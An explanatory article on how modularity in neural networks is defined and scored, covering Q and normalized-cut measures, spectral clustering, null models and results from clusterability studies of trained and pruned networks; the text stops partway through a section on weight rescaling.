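# Defining and measuring modularity in neural networks

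## What modularity is and why people want to measure it

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact more within themselves than with each other. The human body has a separate heart and liver rather than one organ that does both jobs, and engineers build cars and software from components they can test and replace separately. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, may or may not have such parts. Designers fix a network's outline, but training produces most of its internal structure, so people have to look for modules afterwards. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, compared modularity in neural networks to beauty in art, which everyone considers important but nobody can define. Researchers have several ways of scoring modularity, which can give conflicting results for the same network.

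### Neurons, weights and layers

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, and connections that carry numbers between them. Each connection multiplies the number it carries by a weight. A neuron sums its weighted inputs, adds its own constant (the bias), and applies an activation function f to the total. It then passes the result, called its activation, to other neurons. A neuron with inputs x₁ and x₂, weights w₁ and w₂, and bias b has the activation f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b).

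The most popular activation function, according to Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons*, is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). For example, suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. Inputs of 3 and 2 give 6 − 2 − 1 = 3, so the activation is 3. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 − 1 = −3, so the activation is 0. With a bias of −10, the activation would be 0 in both cases, so the bias can decide whether a neuron contributes anything. Another common function, tanh, maps every total to a number between −1 and 1.

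Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, the output layer holds the answer, and hidden layers lie between them. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest design, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Convolutional networks, common in image recognition, slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and the outputs of each filter form a channel. A recurrent network feeds its activations back into itself, so each time step affects the next. Transformers, used in current language models, add a mechanism called attention that moves information between positions in a text. Training usually starts from random weights and changes the weights and biases in many small steps that lower the error on examples. The usual error measures contain no term for modules, so any modules that appear are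 a by-product of training.

### Networks as graphs

Many measures of modularity treat the network as a graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) make each neuron of an MLP a vertex and draw edges between neurons in adjacent layers. Each edge's weight is the absolute value of the connection's weight, so −2 counts as much as +2. In convolutional networks, they use whole channels as vertices. They leave out the biases, so two networks that differ only in their biases have the same graph, even if half the neurons in one never rise above zero.

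A partition sorts the vertices into groups, the candidate modules, so that each vertex belongs to exactly one group. For example, a network might have inputs x₁ and x₂, hidden neurons h₁ and h₂, and outputs y₁ and y₂. Connections of weight 2 link x₁ to h₁, h₁ to y₁, x₂ to h₂, and h₂ to y₂. Two weak connections of weight 0.1 cross between these chains, from x₁ to h₂ and from h₁ to y₂.

If the groups are {x₁, h₁, y₁} and {x₂, h₂, y₂}, the edges inside groups add up to 8 and those between groups add up to 0.2. If the same network is instead grouped by its three layers, every edge runs between groups. Finding a good partition is a task in itself because there are so many to choose from. Six neurons can be split into two groups in 31 ways, and a hundred neurons in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways.

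### Three things called modularity

As a first pass, a system is modular to the extent that it divides into modules with more communication inside them than between them. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) gives nearly the same definition in terms of strong and weak connections. It adds that modules are typically specialised, exchange information only when necessary, and can mostly function independently. The idea goes back at least to Herbert Simon's "near-decomposability", his name for the loose coupling that lets one part of a complex system adapt without upsetting the rest. People have interpreted "communication" in different ways, and as a result they use "modularity" for at least three different things.

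Modularity often refers to an architecture that people assemble from blocks. Stacked layers are a common example. A more deliberate one is the mixture of experts, in which a gating mechanism switches on one or a few sub-networks for each input. Salatiello formally defines a model f as modular if it can be rewritten as f(x) = φ(m₁(x), …, m_M(x)), where the m's are the modules and φ combines their outputs. Usually a routing function also selects which modules are active. Taken literally, this definition includes every model, because f itself can be the single module. It describes how engineers build a system from blocks they know before training starts, but it doesn't measure how modular the trained network is. For example, the layers of an MLP count as modules in this architectural sense, even though neurons in the same layer have no connections to each other.

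Structural modularity is a property of the learned connections, regardless of what the network computes with them. The six-neuron network is structurally modular because it has two tracks of large weights with little between them. *Neuronal Group Communication for Efficient Neural representation* (2025) describes the ideal case as a block-diagonal weight matrix. In this table of weights, neurons of the same group are next to each other, and the large weights form square blocks along the diagonal with few nonzero weights elsewhere.

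A network is functionally modular when different parts serve different functions. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of modules in the mind and list four properties. A module should carry out only part of the overall function, respond only to certain kinds of input, keep working when other modules are damaged, and have limited access to information outside itself. A part can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, it might respond only to faces but stop working whenever its neighbours fail.

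Functional modules can appear in networks that were not designed to have them. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) describes ordinary MLPs that learned several rules for computing with binary sequences. For each rule, the researchers extracted a part of the network, and that part stayed more accurate on that rule than on the others. The separation was incomplete, since the parts kept some performance on the other rules. The amount varied across task families with the overlap between the underlying computations.

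A network's structural modules can be only weakly specialised in function. This is inconvenient, because weights are easier to inspect than function. Béna and Goodman tested the relationship with two recurrent modules, each of which saw its own handwritten digit. To solve the task, each module needed only one bit from the other, namely whether the other digit was odd or even. They varied the number of connections between the modules and measured structural separation on a scale where 0.5 is complete. Networks above 0.4 still showed only weak specialisation, which rose steeply only near 0.5. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) suggests a reason: structural modules become functional ones only if the routes that signals take through the network follow the module boundaries. A few connections between modules may be enough to prevent that.

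The opposite mismatch also occurs. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found recurrent networks in which sorting the neurons by task failed to separate two tasks, although combinations of neurons' activity separated them clearly. So we learn little from a claim that a network "is modular" until we know which sense of the word is meant.

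### Observing and intervening

Researchers can find out what a part of a network does by observing it or by intervening on it. Observing means running the network on ordinary inputs and recording the activations. Intervening means setting an internal value and letting the rest of the network run as usual, and researchers write do(B = b) when they force part B to the value b. If the six-neuron network, with ReLU and no biases, receives only pairs of equal inputs, the activations of h₁ and h₂ are perfectly correlated because the inputs are, but an observer could easily conclude that the two neurons work together. With both inputs at 3, h₁ is 6, h₂ is 6.3, and the outputs y₁ and y₂ are 12 and 13.2. Forcing h₁ to zero lowers y₁ from 12 to 0 but y₂ only from 13.2 to 12.6, and h₂ stays at 6.3. In neuroscience, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) warn that finding a region active during a task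 establishes only a correlation, and Béna and Goodman repeat a comparison with filming a car's speedometer, which shows the speed but explains little about the engine. Brain researchers often have no alternative to observation, since much of their causal evidence in humans comes from injuries. Anyone who has an artificial network's weights can intervene on any neuron as often as they like. Even so, Saha and colleagues note that researchers usually check which neurons respond more to one function than another, and use that in place of the causal test.

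### Why a number is useful

One reason to measure modularity is interpretability, the effort to explain how a network produces its outputs. Filan and colleagues argue that someone studying a modular system can work out what each module does, then combine the pieces into an account of the whole. This could greatly reduce the number of interactions to study. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs that might interact. If they fall into ten modules of a hundred, there are only 49,500 pairs inside modules and 45 pairs of modules to consider, provided that the interactions between modules are simple. A modularity score should check whether they are. Even then, a module may not match a concept a person would recognise, such as "whiskers" or "left half of the image". A good score could show which parts of a network are worth studying, but researchers would still have to work out what those parts do.

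The other reason to measure modularity is to test what causes it. A selection hypothesis holds that some condition of training or evolution makes modular networks more likely. To test one, an experimenter compares networks produced with and without the condition. The effect may be a modest shift in an average, so a yes-or-no verdict is too coarse, and impressions from diagrams are worse. Engineers also need a measure. He et al. distinguish between building modules into an architecture and encouraging them to form during training, and people who try to encourage them can't know whether they succeeded without some measure of the result.

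### The puzzle of evolved networks

Interest in what causes modularity comes in large part from a puzzle about evolution. Organisms are highly modular at many scales, with organs made of tissues and tissues made of cells. Biologists can fuse a subunit of one protein to another protein and the subunit still works, or swap a bacterium's receptor circuit so that the bacterium follows a different chemical. Changes to particular genes can give a fly legs where its antennae should be.

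Genetic algorithms imitate evolution on a computer. The program keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each on a task, copies the best with random changes, and repeats. When researchers evolve small neural networks this way for a fixed task, they tend to get networks that solve the task well but in which nearly everything connects to everything else. Why does natural selection produce separate organs such as hearts and livers when its imitation produces these networks? However, networks trained by ordinary methods often have more structure than random ones.

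A team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small groups work on AI safety research, studied how to measure modularity and which factors select for it, with the alignment researcher John Wentworth as mentor. The team published its work as a sequence of posts, *Selection Theorems*, and continued after the camp with funding from the Centre for Effective Altruism. The proposed factors include tasks that change while their subtasks stay the same, and the resources needed to make connections.

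The team ultimately wanted a selection theorem, which states what kind of internal structure an optimising process, such as natural selection or machine learning, will favour across a broad class of environments. Some results of roughly this form already exist for decision-making. Coherence theorems, for instance, show that under certain assumptions an agent behaves as if it maximised expected utility if no other betting strategy improves on its own. A theorem about modularity would specify the conditions under which selection favours modular systems. This appeals to people working on AI safety because they might then be able to predict something about the inside of a system from how it came about. In particular, the team wondered whether a system's goals could end up in a separate module, where people could find them and perhaps change them, but considered this a distant and doubtful prospect.

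A theorem of this kind can't be stated without a definition of modularity. The definition would have to cover a bacterium, an evolved network of twenty neurons and a transformer with billions of weights, so it can't be a score that depends on the details of one architecture. Experiments run into the same difficulty sooner. If a researcher penalises connections during training and a score computed from connections goes up, the parts of the network may have taken on separate jobs, or the penalty may have thinned out the connections and left those jobs as entangled as before. The researcher can't tell which happened from that score alone.

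## Conditions a measure of modularity should meet

A modularity score can give sensible results on familiar networks and still fail on others, so it helps to list the conditions any acceptable score must meet before choosing one. The AI Safety Camp team did this in 2022 while looking for a "True Name" of modularity, a precise definition that keeps working outside the cases it was designed for. They wanted a score that depends on a partition, gives the right answer in extreme cases, can be applied again inside a module, and is based on the flow of information rather than the wiring. Later work adds that equivalent networks should have equal scores, that scores should be comparable across sizes and architectures, and that a measure needs a stated null model and a rule for choosing the number of modules.

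Two scores from graph theory are useful for trying out these conditions. The normalized cut, or n-cut, is the weight of the edges that leave a module divided by the total weight of all edge ends in that module, summed over all modules. The Q score is the share of edge weight that lies inside modules, minus the share expected there if the same edge ends were joined at random. A low n-cut or a high Q means a modular network.

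### Partitions and extreme cases

A network can be scored for modularity only after someone proposes a way to divide it into modules. In the six-neuron network described earlier, the two tracks give an n-cut of 0.05, while the three layers give 3, the worst possible value for three groups. The team proposed using the partition with the best score, as the most natural way to divide the system. That partition's score then serves as the network's score, but a flexible enough search might find modules in any network. Saha and colleagues checked whether their method of searching for combinations of neurons had this problem. When two tasks overlapped, the search found no modular split even at its best setting.

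A network of two subnetworks with no connection between them should count as perfectly modular. The opposite extreme is a network that no partition divides better than any other, such as six units with an equal connection between every pair. N-cut handles this example well, since all 31 ways of splitting the six units in two have an n-cut of exactly 1.2.

A measure of modularity should not rate a network as perfectly modular just because the whole network has been put into one module. A single module has nothing outside it to communicate with, so if perfect modularity means no communication between modules, every network is perfectly modular. N-cut has this flaw. No weight leaves the single module, so the n-cut is 0, the same as for two isolated subnetworks.

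Q avoids this problem by comparing the weight inside modules with the weight expected there by chance. When the whole network is a single module, all the weight lies inside it, but all of it would at random too, so Q is 1 − 1 = 0. However, Q handles isolated parts badly. Fortunato and Barthélemy show in *Resolution limit in community detection* that a network of m equal, isolated parts has Q = 1 − 1/m, so two isolated halves score only 0.5. Their ring of 30 clusters, each linked to the next, scores 0.876 even though its parts interact.

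Another solution is to exclude the single module by rule. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, score a module by its isolation, the share of its weight that stays inside it. They average this over all modules, and set the score to 0 if there is only one. But this still allows partitions that are almost as trivial. Filan and colleagues sometimes got n-cuts near zero because small groups of neurons had become disconnected from the rest of the network, which stayed connected. They retrained those networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero, since they felt the low values didn't reflect the bulk of the network.

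The same problem comes up when modules are defined by what they do. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, ask whether a classifier splits into parts that together reproduce its decisions on inputs near the border between two classes. A copy of the whole classifier would pass this test, so they also require each part to be clearly smaller than the original and the parts to overlap little. Salatiello's definition has no such requirement.

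### How many modules, and how large

N-cut favours few modules in general. *Selection Theorems* ran into this, and so did *Identification of Natural Modularity*, a post from a 2022 research programme that Wentworth also guided. The post illustrates the problem with a deck of 52 cards, where two cards have a link if they share a suit or a rank. Each card therefore has 12 links within its suit and 3 within its rank.

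| Partition | Groups | N-cut | N-cut per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole deck | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two suits against two | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Suits | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Ranks | 13 | 10.4 | 0.8 |
| Single cards | 52 | 52 | 1 |

The post gives 0.2 for the suits, but that is the figure for one suit. Filan and colleagues interpret the n-cut per group as the probability that a random edge end in a random group leads out of that group. The per-group figure is easier to compare across partitions, but it still gives the whole deck the best score.

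The post proposes a scale-free notion of modularity, which doesn't require choosing the number of modules. It calls k a "natural module number" if exactly one partition into k groups has the lowest n-cut, since k alone then identifies the partition. Four is natural because only the partition into suits reaches the lowest n-cut, 0.8, but two is not, because the choice of which suits to group together is arbitrary.

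The post lists 1, 4, 13 and 52 as the natural numbers for the deck, but 13 doesn't meet the definition. If three suits stay whole, four clubs form a group and the other nine clubs stand alone, the n-cut is 3 × 0.2 + 0.8 + 9 × 1 = 10.4, the same as for the ranks. So the rule excludes the grouping by rank, which any card player would recognise.

Trained networks are harder still, because their edges have weights. When the weights are arbitrary decimals, two partitions almost never tie exactly, so nearly every number of modules would count as natural. The post doesn't solve this problem, but suggests that a solution needs a measure of distance between partitions and a way to treat n-cuts as almost equal. A commenter objected that many other rules pick out a partition with little information, and that nothing shows that this one is right.

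In practice, researchers often just pick the number of groups. Filan and colleagues used 12, then repeated some experiments with other numbers. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, the trained network had a lower n-cut than all 320 shuffled versions of itself in 116 of 120 cases. With 2 groups, no network was significantly more modular than its shuffled versions, so the conclusion depended on the number of groups chosen.

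Q needs no such choice, but it has a built-in scale. In the ring of 30 clusters, each of five fully connected nodes, the separate clusters have a Q of 0.876, but merging them into neighbouring pairs raises it to 0.888. With 20 clusters, keeping them separate gives the higher Q. Whether two clusters count as one module therefore depends on the size of the rest of the network. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) found in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* that an adjustable resolution doesn't fix this. Low settings tend to merge small modules and high settings tend to split large ones, and in networks with modules of very different sizes no setting avoids both.

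Real systems have modules inside modules, so the team wanted a score they could apply again within each module. Fortunato and Barthélemy applied Q this way. In the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, the best partition had 4 modules, and a new search inside each of them found 15 in total. In the gene regulation network of yeast, the same procedure split 9 modules into 57. Reporting a single "correct" number of modules would hide one of these levels, so anyone defining a measure should state the scale it applies to.

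### Information flow and equivalent networks

The team's most demanding condition is that a score should track information flow. Suppose a neuron reacts only to whether its input is above zero. If the input is above zero for half of the examples, the neuron receives 1 bit of information per example. If it is above zero for nine in ten, the neuron receives about 0.47 bits, even though the connection and its weight are the same. A connection into a neuron that never activates carries no information, however large its weight.

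The team guessed that modules correspond to the abstractions a system uses and that abstraction is a matter of information, though they called this guess naive. It was their answer to a possible argument that a theory of what evolution and training favour should be about wiring, because both act on wiring. If the guess is right, modularity is a property of a network together with a set of inputs, and the same weights can have different scores on different data.

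Two networks that compute the same function in the same way should also have the same score. People can renumber a network's neurons or rescale its weights without affecting what it does, and a score that changes when they do so partly measures the notation. *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist, 2026) shows that scores based on weights can fail badly in this respect. It examines a score that supposedly lies between 2 and 6 for well-trained layers. In many of the 100 small image classifiers tested, resetting a layer to its values before training left accuracy good but moved the score far outside that range. Other networks lost most of their accuracy when a layer was randomised, yet kept a score of around 5. This score does not measure modularity, but modularity scores like n-cut and Q are also computed from weights.

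A measure of modularity may need to give different scores to two networks that have the same outputs. For example, one network might copy x₁ and x₂ to its outputs along separate paths, while another computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ in its hidden layer and then recovers both inputs from them. Each hidden neuron in the second network depends on both inputs. It's unclear which internal differences should affect the score, since someone who allows modules made of combinations of neurons could regard the two networks as equivalent.

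### Comparison with chance

Testing a selection hypothesis may require comparing networks of different sizes and architectures, which raw scores don't allow. Filan and colleagues found n-cuts of 10.2 to 10.4 in untrained MLPs and 8.45 to 8.63 in untrained VGGs, which are larger convolutional networks. A network with an n-cut of 9 would therefore count as more modular than an untrained MLP but less modular than an untrained VGG.

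A null model is a randomized network that shows what modularity score (Q) to expect by chance. Researchers should search for its best partition in the same way as for the real network's. Fortunato and Barthélemy note that even random networks can reach a high Q, because a search can pick out accidental clusters.

A claim that a network is "more modular than chance" means little unless the null model is specified, because the choice of null model can reverse the result. Filan and colleagues trained small MLPs with a penalty meant to make them more modular. The average n-cut, which is lower for more modular networks, was 8.93 with the penalty and 10.02 with ordinary training. But when they shuffled the weights within each layer of the penalised networks, the average fell to 8.14, so the trained arrangement was less modular than a random arrangement of the same weights. After pruning, the penalised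 networks did have lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions.

Null models must also treat equivalent networks alike. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) warns that a reference made by permuting a network's own data isn't automatically neutral. It examines whether such a reference stays consistent when the hidden coordinates change but the function doesn't.

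### Can one score meet all the conditions?

Reasonable conditions can be impossible to meet together. *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (Kleinberg, 2002) proves this for methods that sort points into clusters by the distances between them. No such method can meet all three of these conditions: its answer doesn't depend on the unit of distance, suitable distances can produce any partition, and the answer stays the same if the clusters become tighter and move further apart.

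*Axioms for graph clustering quality functions* (van Laarhoven and Marchiori, 2013) points out that the proof doesn't carry over to networks, where a connection can have zero weight. The paper lists six conditions for scores on graphs. One is that strengthening connections inside modules and weakening those between them should never lower the score. Q fails this condition. In one of the paper's examples, weakening a connection between modules lowers Q from 1/8 to 0. N-cut fails the condition that every partition should be the best one for some network, because treating the whole network as a single module scores 0 and no partition can do better.

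Van Laarhoven and Marchiori also construct a score that meets all six conditions. In its simplest form, it adds up (s − 1/γ)/γ over all modules, where s is the share of a module's edge weight that stays inside it and γ is a constant of at least 2. Each extra module can add to the score, but the total rises only if this gain outweighs the loss from the connections cut. For the deck of cards, the division into four suits scores highest whatever the value of γ. With γ = 2, the suits score 0.6, the whole deck 0.25 and the ranks −1.95. So a score can be used to determine the number of modules and still meet the other conditions for graphs. However, this score depends only on wiring, and it isn't a scale for comparing networks, since two isolated parts score 0.5 and ten score 2.5.

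A different objection is that "modularity" names several properties. *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* (Peel, 2016) proved that no algorithm for finding groups in networks can be the best for every such task. *The many facets of community detection in complex networks* (Schaub, Delvenne and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes four aims researchers may have: cutting few links, finding dense groups, finding nodes with similar patterns of connection, and simplifying the description of what flows through the network. These aims can lead to different partitions. For example, neurons in the same layer of an MLP have similar patterns of connection but don't form a dense group.

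Outside graph theory, "modularity" has even more meanings. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) notes that some researchers expect modules to be specialised and not to share their information with other modules, while others associate modularity with regularity. Ten identical copies of one part would be regular but not specialised. Salatiello adds that each field has mostly studied modularity separately from the others, so evolutionary biologists connect it with adaptability and neuroscientists with energy efficiency.

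Even training a network for one of these properties may not produce the others. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a penalty that discouraged groups of neurons from interacting. The resulting networks had smaller circuits, but their groups were no more specialised in particular tasks. So it looks like a bad idea to use a single number for everything people call modularity. A good measure of one property is still possible, and the team's conditions mostly describe a measure of how little the parts of a network communicate with each other.

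From here on, a measure is "robust" if it gives the right results for isolated subnetworks, evenly connected networks and the single module, and if it ranks the same one of two networks as more modular after changes that shouldn't matter. These changes include rewriting a network without altering its computation, choosing another reasonable number of modules or null model, and applying the measure to networks of a different size or architecture.

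## Scores computed from connection weights

The most common way to measure modularity in a neural network uses only its weights, so it requires no data and no runs of the network. Researchers turn the network into a graph and apply a score that network scientists developed for other graphs, such as websites and the links between them. Trained networks get different scores from random ones, but the scores also change when someone changes the weights without altering anything the network computes.

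### Q and the normalized cut

Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced Q in 2004. For a partition of the vertices into modules, the definition is

Q = (1/2m) Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m) δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between vertices i and j, kᵢ is the degree of i (the total weight of its edges), and m is the total edge weight of the network. The factor δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 if i and j are in the same module and 0 otherwise. The term kᵢkⱼ/2m is the null model, roughly the weight expected between i and j by chance.

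An equivalent form is easier to use by hand. Each module contributes the share of all edge weight inside it minus the square of its share of all the degrees, and the score is the sum of these contributions. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, call the two parts the edge contribution and the degree tax.

In an example network with two inputs, two ReLU hidden neurons, two outputs and no biases, the connections along each track (x₁ → h₁ → y₁ and x₂ → h₂ → y₂) have weight 1. The four connections between the tracks have weight 0.25. If each track is a module, 4 of the total weight of 5 lies inside modules, so the edge contribution is 0.8. Each track has half of the total weighted degree, so the degree tax is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Q is therefore 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30.

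The normalized cut of a partition into groups X₁ to X_k is

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

where W(Xᵢ, rest) is the weight of the edges that leave Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ), its volume, is the sum of the degrees in it. In the example, each track has a volume of 5 and edges of total weight 1 leave it, so the n-cut is 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.40. The division by volume has a purpose. As *FairAD* (2025) explains, a search for the partition that simply cuts the least weight often does no more than split a single vertex from the rest.

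The two scores are closely related. If all k modules have the same volume, Q = 1 − (n-cut + 1)/k, so for a fixed number of equal modules they rank partitions the same way. They can disagree when some modules are much larger than others.

Q also varies with the size and density of a network, and studies of evolution often use a normalized version:

Qm = (Q − Q_rand) / (Q_max − Q_rand)

Q_rand is the average Q of randomized networks, and Q_max is the highest Q possible for a network with the same degrees. A Qm of 0 means the network is no more modular than chance, and 1 means it is as modular as possible. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* uses this score, taken from Kashtan and colleagues, to compare the networks of 117 bacteria.

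The example network is small enough to work out the chance level exactly. The four weights in each layer of connections can be arranged in six ways, which makes 36 networks. Their best partitions have an average Q of 0.16. With the same degrees and layers, Q can't exceed 0.5, the value for two separate tracks. Qm is therefore (0.30 − 0.16)/(0.50 − 0.16), or 0.41. Six of the 36 arrangements have a Q of 0.30 and none has more. An arrangement as modular as the original thus comes up by chance one time in six, so nobody could show that a network this small is more modular than chance.

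### Finding a partition by spectral clustering

Finding the partition with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly for every large network. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem, in which each vertex gets a set of real numbers instead of a group label, and then turns the numbers into groups. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, admits that the method looks "slightly mysterious" at first. Filan and colleagues adapted their procedure from this tutorial. It has the following steps:

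1. Write the edge weights in a table A, with one row and one column for each neuron, and put the degrees on the diagonal of a second table D.
2. Compute the Laplacian, L = D − A, and divide each row by that neuron's degree to get the normalized Laplacian.
3. Find the k eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per neuron, that the table only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is small, neurons with strong connections to each other have similar numbers.
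4. Use each neuron's k numbers as its coordinates in a k-dimensional space.
5. Sort these points into k groups with k-means, which places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats.
6. Compute the n-cut of the resulting groups.

For the example with k = 2, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same number for every neuron, as in any graph. The next eigenvalue is 0.4, and its eigenvector is +1 for every neuron in the first track and −1 for every neuron in the second. The six neurons therefore lie at only two points, and k-means separates the tracks. The second eigenvalue equals the n-cut here because the tracks are symmetrical. In general, it is a lower limit on the n-cut of any split into two.

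### Clusterability in trained networks

The first large application of this method was *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which *Clusterability in Neural Networks* superseded a year later. The 2020 paper split each MLP's neurons into four groups and compared each network with 320 shuffled copies. After pruning, which removes the smallest weights, all ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (images of clothes) had a lower n-cut than all of their copies. The same was true of seven of the ten trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one of the ten trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were less modular than all of their copies. The paper described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

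In the 2021 version, Filan and colleagues used 12 groups and 50 shuffled copies. Their MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons. They trained five networks in each condition for 20 passes through the data, then pruned them over another 20 passes until 90% of the weights were zero. They chose pruning because pressure to have few connections may contribute to modularity in biology.

They distinguish absolute from relative clusterability. Absolute clusterability depends only on the network's n-cut, and a lower n-cut means a more clusterable network. Relative clusterability compares the n-cut with those of the shuffled copies, which have the same weights in each layer but in random positions. A network whose n-cut is lower than those of all 50 copies passes a significance test at the 2% level. The table gives average n-cuts for MNIST. Dropout sets random activations to zero during training,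 the L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of their squares.

| Training | N-cut before pruning | Shuffled copies | N-cut after pruning | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.17 | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 10.06 | 2.72 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 8.34 | 8.60 |

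If 12 groups of equal volume were unrelated to the connections, the expected n-cut would be 11. At 8.35, about 70% of the edge weight at a typical group's neurons still leads out of the group. Even the networks with dropout and pruning are far from being a set of separate modules.

Every network trained ordinarily or with dropout scored below all 50 of its copies, both before and after pruning. The effect of dropout is surprising because, as the 2020 paper points out, dropout should make a neuron spread its weight over many inputs in case any one is dropped, which might be expected to reduce clusterability.

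Pruning lowered the n-cut of ordinary networks by 1.14, but it also lowered that of their shuffled copies by 0.98, so most of the drop comes from having fewer connections, regardless of where they are. Networks trained on random images with random labels learned nothing, yet pruning still lowered their n-cut from 10.29 to 9.34, almost the same as their shuffled copies' 9.33. With only 3,000 random images, few enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies (8.75 against 9.15). This is good evidence that the arrangement of the weights comes from learning something, even arbitrary labels, and not from weight updates alone.

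The apparent effect of the L1 penalty depends on which kind of clusterability a paper reports. Before pruning, the penalty lowered the n-cut from 10.02 to 9.06, making networks more clusterable in the absolute sense, but the same networks were much less clusterable than their shuffled copies. A likely reason is that L1 leaves a few large weights among many tiny ones. Shuffling tends to put the large weights in small detached groups, whereas a working network has to keep them on paths from the inputs to the outputs. L1 networks are not always less clusterable than their copies. When the task was to compute 512 polynomials of two numbers, pruned networks with the L1 penalty had an average n-cut of 6.67, against 8.47 for their copies, and all five passed the test.

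Filan and colleagues also tested whether the clusterability of pruned networks depends only on which connections remain or also on the sizes of their weights. They shuffled only the non-zero weights, which keeps the pattern of connections. The resulting networks were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones but less clusterable than the trained networks, so both the pattern and the sizes contribute.

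#### Tasks with separate parts

If modules come from independent subtasks, a task with two independent halves should produce a more modular network. Filan and colleagues tested this with "halves" datasets, in which each input is two narrowed images side by side. In the "same" version, both images belong to the same class, and the correct answer is that class. In the "diff" version, the classes are random, and the correct answer is the last digit of their sum. A network can solve "diff" by identifying each image separately and combining the results at the end.

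With MNIST digits and pruning, the "diff" networks had an n-cut of 8.46, which was 0.72 below that of their shuffled copies, while the "same" networks were only 0.11 below theirs. On Fashion-MNIST the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.41 and 0.35 respectively, and the "diff" networks had the higher n-cut (8.64 against 8.45). With five networks per condition, the MNIST results support the hypothesis, but the Fashion-MNIST results add very little evidence for it.

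A second prediction failed. Filan and colleagues expected that a network trained on both digits and vertical lines would use different regions for each, and so have a lower n-cut than a network trained on either alone. Without dropout, the n-cut was 8.88 for digits and 7.36 for lines, and the two mixtures fell in between, at 7.96 and 8.26. Filan and colleagues warn that the lines are an artificial dataset, but the result counts against the idea that a low n-cut reflects regions specialised in types of input.

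#### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks gave much weaker results. Small ones trained on MNIST without a penalty never had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies, with or without pruning. Larger VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 had an n-cut of 8.19, while their shuffled copies averaged 3.82. Only the combination of pruning and dropout reliably made these VGGs more clusterable than their copies, with an n-cut of 6.34 compared with 7.98 for the copies.

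Six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were all more modular than expected by chance when compared with 100 shuffled copies. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, while its shuffled copies averaged 4.185 with a standard deviation of 0.001. That gap is 60 standard deviations but only 1.4% of the score. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut, 2.91, but its shuffled copies averaged 2.94, so nearly all of its modularity comes from the parallel branches that its designers built in. The p-values show that training arranged the weights in a way that chance rarely does, but not that the networks are very modular.

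#### Scores that follow from the set-up

Another experiment suggests that networks can perform a task equally well but have very different n-cuts because of their initial weights. Before training, Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags. They multiplied the initial weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. After ordinary training and pruning on MNIST, these networks had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 for networks with standard initial weights, and practically the same test accuracy. The method had little effect on convolutional networks.

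N-cut can also fall to zero because of a few stray neurons. Every group adds one term to the sum, whatever its size. If 11 tiny fragments are disconnected from the rest of a network, they can form 11 of the 12 groups, with everything else in the twelfth, and all 12 terms are zero. This explains the near-zero scores that led Filan and colleagues to retrain some of their L2 networks. Q is less vulnerable because a group with almost all the volume has a degree tax close to 1, which leaves Q near 0. Retraining was reasonable, but the decision to retrain depended on the scores, so an automatic rule such as a minimum module size would be easier to defend.

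### One function, several scores

If the total input to a ReLU neuron becomes ten times larger, so does its activation. In the worked example, we can multiply the weights into h₁ by 10, to 10 and 2.5, and divide the weights out of it by 10, to 0.1 and 0.025. The activation of h₁ is then ten times larger, but its outgoing weights are a tenth as large, so both outputs stay the same for every input.

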